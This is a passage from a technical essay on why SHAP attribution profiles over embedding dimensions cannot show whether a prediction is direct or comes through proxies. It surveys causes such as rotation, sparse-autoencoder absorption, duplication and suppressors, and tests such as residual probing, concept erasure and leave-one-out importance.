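A rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged but can change the sum of their absolute values, so rotation alone can put $N$ anywhere between 1 and the number of dimensions $M$. If the target lies along a random direction, $N$ is close to $2M/\pi$. For 64 dimensions this is about 41, and the largest single share is typically about 5%. A shuffled target gives about the same $N$, so $N$ cannot distinguish a target that is perfectly encoded from one that is not encoded at all.

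### Why SHAP depends on the axes

SHAP treats each latent coordinate as a player in a Shapley game. Rotating the latent space replaces these coordinates with different ones. The new attributions add up to the same prediction as the old ones, but the Shapley axioms do not otherwise relate the two sets.

SHAP is much less sensitive to how we record a single coordinate. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes a condition called affine scale invariance, under which a feature's units and zero point don't affect its attribution. Temperature, for instance, should get the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) proved that any invertible transformation of individual inputs leaves their importance unchanged, provided the function changes to match. Their Shapley measure divides the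 variance of the output instead of a single prediction. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) also finds that Shapley values don't change when a new encoding preserves each feature's information.

Mixing the coordinates does change the shares, even when one averages squares instead of absolute values. In Owen and Prieur's measure, an independent input of a linear function gets its squared weight times its variance. The shares in encoding C are therefore 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, and the rotation changes them to 0.64, 0.36 and less than 0.01.

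Recoding even a single feature can change its SHAP attribution if the recoding discards information. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that binning a continuous feature can substantially change its SHAP importance even when the classifier stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that binning changed the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but materially changed the SHAP attribution in a large majority of individual cases. The overall ranking of features barely changed, which suggests that an attribution profile, which averages over inputs, is somewhat protected from this kind of recoding. Averaging does not protect against rotation, because rotation changes the averages themselves.

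### When axes can be expected to mean something

The encoder's design determines whether a coordinate deserves more attention than any other direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the axes a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes them special. Usually this is an activation function that acts on each coordinate separately, which can encourage features to line up with the axes. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect any one dimension to differ from other directions.

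*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the algebra for a network of two linear layers. If the first layer computes $W_1x$, we can rotate its output by a matrix $O$ and build the reverse rotation into the second layer:

$$W_2\,O^{-1}\,O\,W_1x = W_2W_1x.$$

The network computes the same function, although every coordinate between the layers has changed. A single coordinate could therefore represent anything.

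The same is true of an encoder whose training loss depends only on distances or dot products between embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every distance and dot product unchanged, so the loss does not favour any particular axes.

Researchers have disagreed about whether single units are more meaningful than other directions in networks with activation functions. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with the images whose activations lay furthest along random directions. Both sets had recognisable themes, such as digits with a lower left loop, and the paper concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting a representation.

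*Network Dissection* (2017) took 256 units from AlexNet, an image network trained on photographs of places, and counted how many distinct visual concepts matched a single unit, rather than relying on visual impressions. It then applied a random rotation to the units and counted again to test whether the original axes were special. The longer study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested.

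Later work supports the idea that such axes are special. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image networks trained from different random starting weights. Their units matched better in the original axes than after a random rotation, and the match worsened gradually as the rotation increased. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), activation functions designed to favour other directions made the activations cluster around those directions only, so the activation function seems to determine where they cluster. But *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* also tested whether later layers could learn to undo a random rotation, and concluded that the basis matters but that a network does not need a particular one to reach the same accuracy.

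These studies make a dedicated dimension more plausible in some embeddings than in others. But even a network that aligns common visual concepts with its units can represent a researcher's target along a direction that combines several units. The source of an embedding is therefore worth checking before interpreting its profile. Coordinates taken directly after an activation function are more likely to be individually meaningful than those taken from a final linear projection, which may have no individual meaning.

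A researcher can also test whether the axes matter for a particular target by applying many random rotations to the standardised embedding, refitting the readout each time and comparing the resulting effective numbers with the original one. If the original is no lower than the rotated ones, the axes have no special relation to the target, and the spread of the attributions is not evidence of whether the prediction is indirect.

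### Choosing new axes

One response to arbitrary axes is to construct better ones. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and Friedler, 2019) did this to audit models for features that influence the outcome only through proxies. It used disentangled representations to identify the proxies and measure how much each affected the classifier. Its "indirect influence" concerns a feature's effect on a model's output, not how a readout predicts a target, but the approach shows that choosing axes deliberately can make attributions more informative.

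Making the dimensions independent still leaves a choice of axes. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) transform correlated features into independent ones, measure the importance of the independent features without using SHAP, and then assign that importance back to the original features. They stress that changing the transformation changes the quantity being measured.

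Their introductory example uses the square root of the correlation matrix to remove correlation between the features, which treats them all alike. In encoding B, this gives the new coordinates weights of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.87, and a SHAP profile of (0.22, 0.22, 0.56). The earlier adjustment that kept the proxies unchanged gave a profile of (0.35, 0.35, 0.31), and the one that kept the target unchanged gave (0, 0, 1). The coordinates within each set are independent, and all three sets contain the same information.

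In the running example, $a$, $b$ and $u$ are independent normal variables with equal variance, so their joint distribution is the same after any rotation. No method that uses only the embeddings, including principal component analysis, can therefore tell the original axes from a rotated set. Identifying them would require labels or some departure from this symmetry.

### Sparse autoencoders, splitting and absorption

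Sparse autoencoders are based on the assumption that most concepts are absent from most inputs, so they are trained to find directions that describe each input with only a few active latents. Rotating the embedding before training makes no difference in principle, because rotating the autoencoder's weights to match gives the same reconstruction error and sparsity. A SHAP profile over the latents therefore does not depend on the original axes.

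But the new latents can spread a concept too. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies two ways this happens. In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several more specific ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "mathematics". In feature absorption, a latent appears to track a general concept but fails to activate on some examples of it, because a more specific latent has taken over the general concept's direction.

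In experiments on the first letters of words, one autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B had a latent, 6510, that activated on most words that start with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which tracks the word "short", activated instead. Its output direction pointed only slightly towards the "starts with S" direction (cosine similarity 0.12). But it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

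Chanin and colleagues then set latent 1085, the latent for "short", to zero. This had a far larger effect on the model's ability to identify the word's first letter than zeroing any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before zeroing it, the effect was no longer significant, so the latent did carry information about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Whenever "short" is active, "starts with S" is active too. Separate latents for the two concepts would both have to activate, but if one latent represents both, the autoencoder gets the same reconstruction with only one active latent.

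To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues built artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, the autoencoder learned one latent for each. They then made feature 1, active in 5% of inputs, occur only with feature 0, active in 25%. The latent for feature 0 now activated only when feature 1 was absent, and the latent for feature 1 represented both features.

The readout for feature 0 now has to add the two latents. A latent that contributes 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a mean absolute marginal SHAP value of $2p(1-p)$. This gives 0.32 for the general latent, which is active in 20% of inputs, and 0.095 for the specific one, so the SHAP profile is (0.77, 0.23). If five specific latents, each active in 4% of inputs, absorbed the same feature, the general latent would receive only 20% of the credit and the effective number would be about 6.

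The specific latents also predict their own features, so absorption produces overlap as well as spread. The profile would look as though the readout infers the first letter from the word's identity, even though the original activations represent the first letter directly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds released by others, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. No single latent matched the accuracy of a linear probe on the original activations. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that absorption worsens as autoencoders get wider. Newer designs may help. The same paper notes that Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller sets of latents inside larger ones, were the strongest designs at moderate sparsity on the SAEBench benchmark. *C²R* (2026) proposes a training penalty that encourages consistent use of latents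 across inputs, and reports much less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. A diffuse profile over sparse latents still needs to be compared with a probe on the original embedding.

### Duplicated dimensions

An encoder may store the same quantity more than once. If two dimensions both equal $t$, the readout $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$ equals $t$ whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Weights of 1 and 0 give a profile of (1, 0), and weights of 0.5 each give (0.5, 0.5). With ten copies and equal weights, the effective number is 10.

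Exact copies are unusual, but noisy ones produce the same spread without any arbitrary choice of weights. Suppose each of ten dimensions contains $t$ plus independent noise with the same variance as $t$. Any single dimension explains 50% of the target's variance, but the average of all ten explains 91% because most of the noise cancels. The best readout therefore weights them equally, and each gets a tenth of the credit even though it represents only the target.

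Importance measures differ sharply in how they divide credit between duplicate inputs. Owen and Prieur consider $f = 10^6x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1 = 10^6x_2$. Their measure gives the two inputs equal importance, because each determines the other and the output. Conditional SHAP also splits the credit equally. Marginal SHAP uses the weights in the formula and gives $x_1$ a trillion times as much credit as $x_2$. More generally, Sarpong and Commey state that the marginal and conditional SHAP values of perfectly correlated features can differ by an arbitrary factor.

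Measures based on removing a feature make the opposite mistake. Du and colleagues examine a model with two identical inputs and show that removing either one does not reduce accuracy, whatever their weights. Their own measure gives both inputs full importance because each carries the whole signal. If a target is stored twice with equal weights, each copy therefore scores 0.5 with marginal SHAP, 0 with removal and 1 with Du and colleagues' measure.

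In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar treats duplication as the extreme case of correlation. Interpreting each copy of a duplicated feature in isolation is meaningless, and he argues that correlated features pose a similar problem because they may reflect the same underlying variable. Grouping strongly correlated latent dimensions reveals close copies, but the noisy copies above have a correlation of only 0.5, so a high threshold would miss them. Removing random subsets of the credited dimensions is more useful in that case, because the score falls only slowly when the remaining dimensions carry the same information.

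### Penalties that split weight

A ridge penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the readout's squared weights, favours an even split between duplicate dimensions because two weights of 0.5 add half as much to this sum as a single weight of 1. It also moves credit from a dedicated dimension to dimensions that are merely correlated with it.

Encoding B shows the effect. With a penalty, the readout reduces its weight on $t$ and recovers part of the lost accuracy from $a$ and $b$:

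| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weights on $a$, $b$, $t$ | Marginal SHAP profile | Variance of $t$ explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.78 | (0.12, 0.12, 0.76) | 99% |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.18, 0.39 | (0.24, 0.24, 0.52) | 83% |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the proxies get almost a quarter of the credit, but the score drops by only about one percentage point. A researcher who chose the penalty by held-out accuracy might not notice the drop. With $\lambda = 1$, the marginal profile is close to the conditional SHAP profile of the unpenalised readout, although here the readout actually uses the proxies.

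If this is the cause, the profile changes with the strength of the penalty. Refitting with a much weaker penalty should return the credit to the dedicated dimension, provided there are enough examples to keep the weights stable. Concentration under a Lasso doesn't prove that a dimension is dedicated, because the Lasso may select arbitrarily among near-duplicates, as it did with the correlated genes.

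### Targets made of several quantities

Some targets are defined as combinations of other quantities. Body mass index is weight divided by the square of height, so its logarithm is log weight minus twice log height. An embedding with one dimension for log weight and another for log height is enough to calculate it. If both are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.2 for log weight and 0.04 for log height, the profile of log body mass index is (0.71, 0.29). Both dimensions also help predict other targets.

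This profile has the spread and overlap of indirect prediction, and the prediction is indirect by definition if weight and height are on the list of proxies. But weight and height determine body mass index exactly, so the target contains no additional information for the encoder to miss. It would therefore be misleading to say that the embedding lacks the target and only predicts it from correlates. Similarly, an index that averages ten equally important and independent scores would have an effective number of 10 because it is calculated from all ten.

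This cause is usually apparent from the target's definition, before any calculation. If a formula gives the target from quantities that the embedding represents, we should expect a diffuse profile. Composite targets differ from encoding A in accuracy, because their components allow a perfect prediction. But an index can include a component that the embedding lacks, and then both explanations apply.

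### Weak signals and fitted noise

The accidental weights of an overfitted readout matter most when the target is hard to predict. Suppose one of $M$ independent, standardised dimensions has a true weight of $\beta$, the others are irrelevant, and the target has a variance of 1. An ordinary least-squares readout fitted to $n$ examples, with $n$ much larger than $M$, gives each irrelevant dimension an average absolute weight of about

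$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta^2}{n}}.$$

Each accidental weight is small, but there are $M - 1$ of them. With 128 dimensions, 1,000 examples and $\beta = 0.2$, the relevant dimension explains 4% of the variance and gets about 6% of the attribution. The rest falls on dimensions unrelated to the target.

Collecting more data distinguishes fitted noise from real dependence on many dimensions. With 100,000 examples, the relevant dimension's share rises to about 39%, and with ten million to about 86%. If the target really depended on dozens of dimensions, the attribution would stay diffuse as the data grew. When more data are unavailable, a researcher can instead compare readouts fitted to separate halves of the data.

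A model is more likely to fit noise when the target is poorly encoded. This is easy to mistake for indirect prediction, because both produce limited accuracy and a diffuse attribution profile. But indirect prediction gives credit to dimensions that predict proxies for the target, while fitting noise scatters credit regardless of what the dimensions represent.

### Suppressor dimensions

A suppressor gets credit for cancelling noise in another dimension, as the coordinate for $c$ did in the earlier example.

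Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a more general case. The target $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature contains $y$ plus noise, and the other contains only noise. The noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The best linear classifier gives the features weights in the ratio

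$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}.$$

Marginal SHAP assigns the suppressor a nonzero attribution unless the noises are uncorrelated. If $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $c = 0.8$, the suppressor gets about a third of the profile. Conditional SHAP does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's value is still nonzero and also depends on the other feature.

An example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) suggests how this could look in an embedding. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. If an embedding has separate dimensions for blood pressure and age, a readout for the disease will use both. The readout uses the age dimension to correct the blood pressure reading, but because that dimension also predicts age, a researcher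 might conclude that the model partly predicts the disease from the patient's age.

Besides checking for correlation with the target, Wilming and colleagues consider the pattern, which is the covariance between each feature and the model's output. It is zero for the suppressor in their example. However, it cannot replace SHAP for finding dedicated dimensions, because it can also be nonzero for features that the readout does not use. In encoding B, it is 0.6 for $a$, 0.6 for $b$ and 1 for $t$. Wilming and colleagues also expect real suppressors to have some association with the target, so a feature with a small correlation could still be a suppressor.

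It is unclear how much credit suppressors receive in practice. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three datasets of cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared mostly on dogs. In the second, it appeared equally often on both animals, and the third had no watermarks. They tested all the classifiers on images with and without the watermark.

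GradientSHAP and four other methods gave the watermarked area more importance whenever the watermark was present, even for classifiers that had never been trained on watermarked images. Whether the watermark had been informative in training made very little difference. Clark and colleagues attribute this mainly to visual features such as sharp edges rather than to suppression. Their features were pixels, so the result may not carry over to latent dimensions, but it is another reason not to treat a feature's attribution as evidence that it carries information about the target.

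### One proxy on one dimension

Indirect prediction can also produce a perfectly concentrated profile. Take a new target with a correlation of 0.9 with $a$:

$$t' = 0.9a + 0.436u.$$

Suppose an encoder represents $a$ on one dimension and fills the other two with noise. The best readout is $0.9a$, so the profile is (1, 0, 0) and the effective number is 1. Removing the first dimension reduces accuracy from 81% to zero. The attribution suggests a dedicated dimension for $t'$, but the prediction is entirely indirect because the embedding contains nothing about $u$.

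$a$ and $t'$ have identical profiles, so only the overlap gives a warning, as with the imagined coordinate for total fat. The dimension also predicts $a$ perfectly but $t'$ only to 81%, which suggests that it represents $a$. This comparison is less reliable with real data, because a target measured with more error than its proxy would also score lower.

A concentrated profile therefore needs as much scrutiny as a diffuse one, especially since a readout may well be most accurate on targets with one strong proxy.

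### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Pattern | Distinguishing sign |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding lacks the target's own part, and there are several proxies | Credit falls on the proxies' dimensions in proportion to their weights | Accuracy stops at what the proxies explain, and the embedding adds nothing once they are known |
| The axes do not line up with the target | Credit spreads over many dimensions, often shared ones | Rotation changes the effective number but not the accuracy of a linear readout |
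| A sparse autoencoder splits or absorbs the target | Credit falls on several specific latents | A probe on the original embedding is more accurate than any single latent |
| Several dimensions duplicate the target | Similar shares on dimensions that all predict the target | Accuracy falls slowly as dimensions are removed |
| A ridge penalty splits the weight | Some credit moves from a dedicated dimension to its correlates | A weaker penalty concentrates the profile |
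| The target combines several quantities | Credit falls on the dimensions of its components | A formula gives the target from those components |
| The readout fits noise | Many small shares on unrelated dimensions | More data concentrates the profile, and the small weights differ between samples |
| A dimension acts as a suppressor | Credit falls on a dimension that represents something else | That dimension has little or no correlation with the target |
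| The embedding contains one strong proxy and lacks the target's own part | All the credit falls on one dimension | The target and the proxy have the same profile, and the dimension predicts the proxy better |

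## Tests that separate direct from indirect prediction

An attribution profile cannot show whether a prediction is direct, because it doesn't include a comparison between the embedding and the proxies. Tests that make this comparison need a measured value of each proxy for every example, and a latent dimension that seems to represent the proxy cannot replace that measurement.

### The proxy-only baseline

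The simplest test compares the held-out scores of two models, one that predicts the target from the measured proxies alone and one that also uses the embedding. The difference is what the embedding adds. In the running example, $a$ and $b$ alone explain 72% of the target's variance. Adding encoding A leaves this at 72%, so A predicts the target indirectly. Adding B or C raises it to 100%, so B and C predict the target directly.

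Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this comparison for language models. With $p$ for the proxies and $z$ for the embedding, they compute

$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}([p; z]) - \text{Perf}([p; 0]),$$

where the zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. A more common practice is to score the embedding alone and subtract the baseline's score, which can go badly wrong. Suppose an embedding contains only $u$. It explains 28% of the target and the proxies explain 72%, so the subtraction gives −44 points and the embedding looks useless. But the two together explain 100%, and the gain is 28 points.

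The choice matters with real data too. Hewitt and colleagues predicted parts of speech from two layers of the language model ELMo, using context-free word embeddings as the baseline. With subtraction, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With conditional probing, they scored 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the second layer's apparent deficit was in information that the baseline already supplied.

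The test can fail if the baseline model is too simple. Suppose the target is $0.6a + 0.6b + 0.374(a^2 - 1)$, which $a$ and $b$ determine completely. A linear baseline explains only 72% of its variance, so an encoder that stores $a^2$ would appear to add 28 points of direct information. The baseline must therefore be at least as flexible as the readout.

For a yes-or-no target, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, worked out how far a proxy alone can go. In their medical example, the target is whether a chest X-ray shows a chest tube, and the proxy is a diagnosis of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They score predictions by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. The diagnosis alone reaches

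$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0.88 - 0.11| \approx 0.89.$$

They prove that an embedding that scores above this ceiling must add information, but a lower score is inconclusive. For example, after they erased linear information about tubes from the embeddings, an attacker who saw only the embedding did worse at predicting tubes than the diagnosis alone, yet tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

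### The residual test

The residual test subtracts the proxies' predictions from the target and checks whether the embedding can predict the remainder. It uses cross-fitting, so no model predicts an example it was trained on.

1. Split the examples into five folds, keeping related examples (such as all X-rays of one patient) together.
2. For each fold, train a flexible model on the other four to predict the target from the proxies. Subtract its predictions from the targets in the held-out fold to get the remainders $r$.
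3. Do the same for each latent dimension, subtracting the part that the proxies predict.
4. For each fold, train a readout on the other four to predict $r$ from the adjusted latent dimensions, and record its predictions $\hat r$ in the held-out fold.
5. Compute the explained share, $1 - \sum (r - \hat r)^2 / \sum r^2$.
6. Shuffle the remainders among the examples and repeat steps 4 and 5 many times, to see what share arises by chance.

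In all three encodings, the remainder is $0.529u$. Encoding A contains nothing about $u$, so the explained share is 0. In B, subtracting the part of the coordinate $t$ that $a$ and $b$ predict leaves exactly $0.529u$, and C stores $u$, so the explained share is 1 in both.

Cross-fitting matters because a readout always fits some of the noise in its own training data. With 128 latent dimensions and 1,000 training examples, an ordinary least-squares readout would explain about 13% of the training variance in a remainder unrelated to the dimensions.

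An embedding that contains only $t$ explains all of the remainder with step 3 but just 28% without it, because most of the variation in $t$ comes from the proxies. Leaving out step 3 does no harm in B, because the readout can do the subtraction with the coordinates $a$ and $b$.

A non-linear readout should also receive the proxies as inputs. He et al. give an extreme case in which the target and the proxy are independent coin flips, and the embedding records only whether they differ. The embedding alone gives no information about the target, but combined with the proxy it determines the target exactly. If the readout includes the proxies, it is also worth running step 4 on the proxies alone. If they explain anything, the model in step 2 was too simple.

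Unlike plain accuracy, the test still works when the target is measured with error. When the error variance is 0.39, as in the earlier example, B and C explain 42% of the remainder and A still explains none.

### Proxies that nobody measured

A positive result rules out only the proxies on the list. Suppose a researcher measures $a$ but has never thought of $b$. In encoding A, the remainder is then $0.6b + 0.529u$, and the coordinate $b$ explains 56% of it. However much data the researcher had, they would wrongly conclude that the prediction is direct, when the embedding has supplied another proxy.

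Measuring a proxy badly has a similar effect. If the recorded values of $a$ and $b$ each contain error with a variance of 0.25, they explain only 58% of the target. Encoding A, which stores both quantities exactly, still explains 72% of the target, and it explains 34% of the remainder instead of 0. This could easily happen in practice, since an encoder that processes a whole image may estimate a proxy better than a single noisy measurement does.

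One remedy is to train readouts for the proxies and add their predictions to the list. In A, these readouts return the exact $a$ and $b$, and the explained share falls back to 0. However, this can hide direct prediction. If an embedding contains only $t$, its best prediction of $a$ is $0.6t$, so the list of proxies then includes a scaled copy of the target.

A result near 0 has fewer alternative explanations, provided the readout was flexible enough and the target was not too noisy. In that case, the embedding adds nothing detectable to the proxies already measured.

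### Evaluation where the correlation is broken

Another approach keeps the fitted readout and changes the test data. We pair examples that have the same proxies but different targets, and count how often the readout ranks the two correctly. For $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the readout from A returns 0.9 whatever the value of $u$, so it ranks pairs at chance, with an expected score of 50%. The readouts from B and C rank every pair correctly.

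The matching has to be close. If we only sort the examples into four groups, by whether $a$ and $b$ are above or below average, the proxies still vary a lot within each group. In encoding A, the readout then explains 48% of the variance within the groups, even though its prediction is entirely indirect.

We can also reverse the correlation by choosing pairs in which the example with the higher $0.6a + 0.6b$ has the lower target. About 18% of random pairs qualify, so there is plenty of data. The readout from A gets all of these pairs wrong, and the readouts from B and C get them all right.

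Measurement error in the target changes how to interpret the reversed test, because many of the selected pairs are reversed only by the error. With an error variance of 0.39, the readouts from B and C get about 50% right, the same as guessing, while a readout that relied only on the proxies would still score 0.

Resampling is less dependable here. It gives more weight to examples that go against the correlation between the target and the proxies, until the target no longer depends on the proxies in the weighted data. If the variables are normally distributed and keep their original spread, these weights have infinite variance once the target's correlation with the proxies' joint prediction exceeds 0.5. In the running example this correlation is 0.85, so a few extreme examples would determine the result.

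An embedding may contain direct information about the target even if the readout fails these tests. Kumar and colleagues showed that a classifier can put weight on correlated features even when the target's own features are sufficient. Refitting the readout on the matched data shows whether the readout was poor or the embedding lacks the information.

### Erasing the proxies

We can remove the proxies from the embedding instead of adjusting the target or the test data, then refit the readout and record how much of the target it still explains. Deleting the coordinates $a$ and $b$ is not enough, because in B this would leave $t$, which still contains all the proxies' information about the target.

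Research on concept erasure offers better tools, mostly developed to stop models from using attributes such as gender. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) reviews the linear methods. INLP, an early method, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the embedding so that this classifier no longer works, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the concept. *LEACE* (2023) achieves the same result in one calculation.

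LEACE rests on a theorem about concepts that divide the examples into classes. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average embedding. This is equivalent to zero covariance between each coordinate and each class label. Among all linear edits that achieve this, the following one changes the embedding least:

$$r(z) = z - W^{+} P\, W\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z]).$$

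Here $W$ rescales the embedding so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. In effect, LEACE predicts the concept linearly from the embedding and then subtracts from each coordinate the part those predictions explain. The same formula works for continuous proxies, after which linear regression can no longer predict them.

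Erasing $a$ and $b$ from encoding A leaves only the noise, so the refitted readout explains 0% of the target. In B the coordinate $t$ shrinks to $0.529u$, and in C the coordinate $u$ stays unchanged. The refitted readout explains 28% of the target in both B and C.

Encoding B drops from 100% to 28%, although its original readout never used $a$ or $b$, so the size of the drop does not measure how much of the prediction was indirect. He and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable. If the target and the erased quantity are associated, no linear score computed after the erasure can track the target without distortion, because that score would also carry information about the erased quantity. The relevant result is whether the score after erasure is above 0.

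They also derive the size of the loss for yes-or-no labels, here with chest tube status erased and pneumothorax as the target. Suppose a readout ranks 90% of pairs correctly among patients with the same tube status, its scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and erasure doesn't change these within-group rankings. Its accuracy then falls to about 62% when it compares patients who have both a pneumothorax and a tube with patients who have neither. These are the most common pairs between the tube and no-tube groups.

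Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the covariance with the erased quantity that remains among examples with the same target. Applying the same idea to the running example, with $t$ held fixed, leaves nothing useful in A, while B and C both keep $t$ itself and explain 100%. The two kinds of erasure also fail in opposite cases. LEACE removes everything from an embedding that contains only $t$, which wrongly suggests indirect prediction, while TC-LEACE removes everything from an embedding that contains only $u$.

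Erasure becomes less reliable as the target's direction approaches a proxy's. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two directions with cosine similarity $\rho$. Removing one by a perpendicular projection leaves a share $1 - \rho^2$ of the other's squared length, which is 64% at $\rho = 0.6$ but only 10% at 0.95. A slanted projection can leave the second direction unchanged, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or 3.2 at $\rho = 0.95$. Noise in the embedding may hide the small signal that the test is meant to detect.

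The guarantee also covers only linear readouts and the data used to fit the eraser. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that non-linear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. For example, if encoding A also stored $a^3$, and $a$ had a standard normal distribution, erasure would leave $a^3 - 3a$. A tree-based readout could partly recover $a$ from this and so predict the target indirectly. It is safer to use a linear readout, fitted and tested on examples the eraser has not seen. Non-linear erasers exist, but Avitan and Goldberg (2026), in *MANCE*, warn that removing a concept risks damaging others correlated with it, such as the target here. Their method keeps its edits close to the region where real embeddings lie.

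### Conditional mutual information

All the tests so far depend on a choice of model. Conditional mutual information states the same question without one. It measures how much the embedding reduces uncertainty about the target once the proxies are known. For normally distributed variables it is

$$I(t; z \mid p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{Var}(t \mid p)}{\text{Var}(t \mid p, z)}.$$

The conditional mutual information between the embedding and the target, given the proxies, is 0 in encoding A. In B and C it is infinite, because the embedding and the proxies together leave no uncertainty about the target, but it falls to 0.27 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) if the target has measurement error with variance 0.39.

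A study of simulated galaxies shows why the choice of conditioning variables matters. Van den Bussche, Deger and colleagues (2026), in *pop-cosmos*, trained a variational autoencoder on the optical spectra of 90,000 mock galaxies. Five latent dimensions were enough to reconstruct the spectra, and a sixth did not improve accuracy. They interpreted these dimensions with mutual information, not SHAP values. The five matched stellar mass, recent star formation, dust, and two aspects of how strongly the gas is ionised.

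Stellar metallicity, the share of heavy elements in the stars, had no latent dimension of its own. Its effects were spread over the dimensions for mass, star formation and dust. The stars' average age was also split between the dimensions for star formation and mass. The informal inference would be that the autoencoder has no representation of metallicity and can predict it only from the other properties.

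The study does not test whether the latent dimensions predict metallicity directly. It measured ordinary mutual information between each latent dimension and each galaxy property. It also calculated conditional mutual information between each latent dimension and the *spectrum*, given the other latent dimensions, but this only shows which part of the spectrum each dimension controls. Encodings A and C would both produce the reported pattern. A test of directness would measure how much information all five dimensions together carry about metallicity once mass, star formation, dust and the gas properties are known. Because the galaxies are simulated, the true value of every property is available, so this residual test would be straightforward to run.

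Conditional mutual information can detect relationships that linear tests miss. Zheng and Raskutti point out that two remainders can have zero covariance and still depend on each other, for example if one is the square of the other and the distribution is symmetric. But conditional mutual information is difficult to estimate for large embeddings, and it doesn't measure how accessible the information is. Hewitt and colleagues note that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version. An encoder that only scrambled its input would therefore pass the test for every target that the input determines. Hewitt and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by counting only the information that a chosen family of readouts can use.

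### Leaving dimensions out

Leave-one-out importance, or LOCO (for "leave out covariates"), removes one feature, refits the model and records the loss in explained variance. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) compares LOCO with Shapley values. The Shapley values in that paper divide a model's predictive performance among the features, whereas SHAP values divide a single prediction.

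They describe a case in which the outcome depends on every feature except the first, but the first is perfectly correlated with the rest. Its Shapley value can be large, although the outcome has no functional link to it. Its leave-one-out importance is 0. A milder version appears in encoding B:

| Encoding | Shapley shares of explained variance | Leave-one-out importance | MinShap |
|---|---|---|---|
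| A: $a$, $b$, noise | 0.36, 0.36, 0 | 0.36, 0.36, 0 | 0.36, 0.36, 0 |
| B: $a$, $b$, $t$ | 0.18, 0.18, 0.64 | 0, 0, 0.28 | 0, 0, 0.28 |
| C: $a$, $b$, $u$ | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 | 0.36, 0.36, 0.28 |

In encoding B, $a$ and $b$ together get over a third of the Shapley credit but no leave-one-out credit. Leave-one-out has the opposite weakness when the target is stored more than once, because removing one copy doesn't worsen the prediction, so no copy gets credit. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest removing a growing group of features, starting with those most correlated with the feature of interest. They also divide the feature's importance by the variance it has left once the other features are known. For $t$ in encoding B, this gives 0.28/0.28 = 1, which is its squared readout weight.

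They considered removing the effect of correlation altogether by calculating what the importance would be if the feature were independent of the others. This requires predictions for combinations of features that hardly occur in the data, which is the same problem marginal SHAP has with impossible latent vectors. The corrected measure was far too small in one of their simulations for this reason, and they recommend the simpler version.

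The proxy-only baseline is a leave-one-out test that leaves out the whole embedding as one feature, so two of their practical warnings apply to it. First, random forests underestimated the importance of a feature that was correlated with the others. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to the residuals largely fixed this. Second, confidence intervals are unreliable when the true importance is close to 0, which is the case where we want to know whether a prediction is indirect. As a stopgap, they widen the interval by the outcome's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With 1,000 examples and a target of variance 1, this adds 0.03 on each side, so a gain of two or three points cannot be distinguished from no gain.

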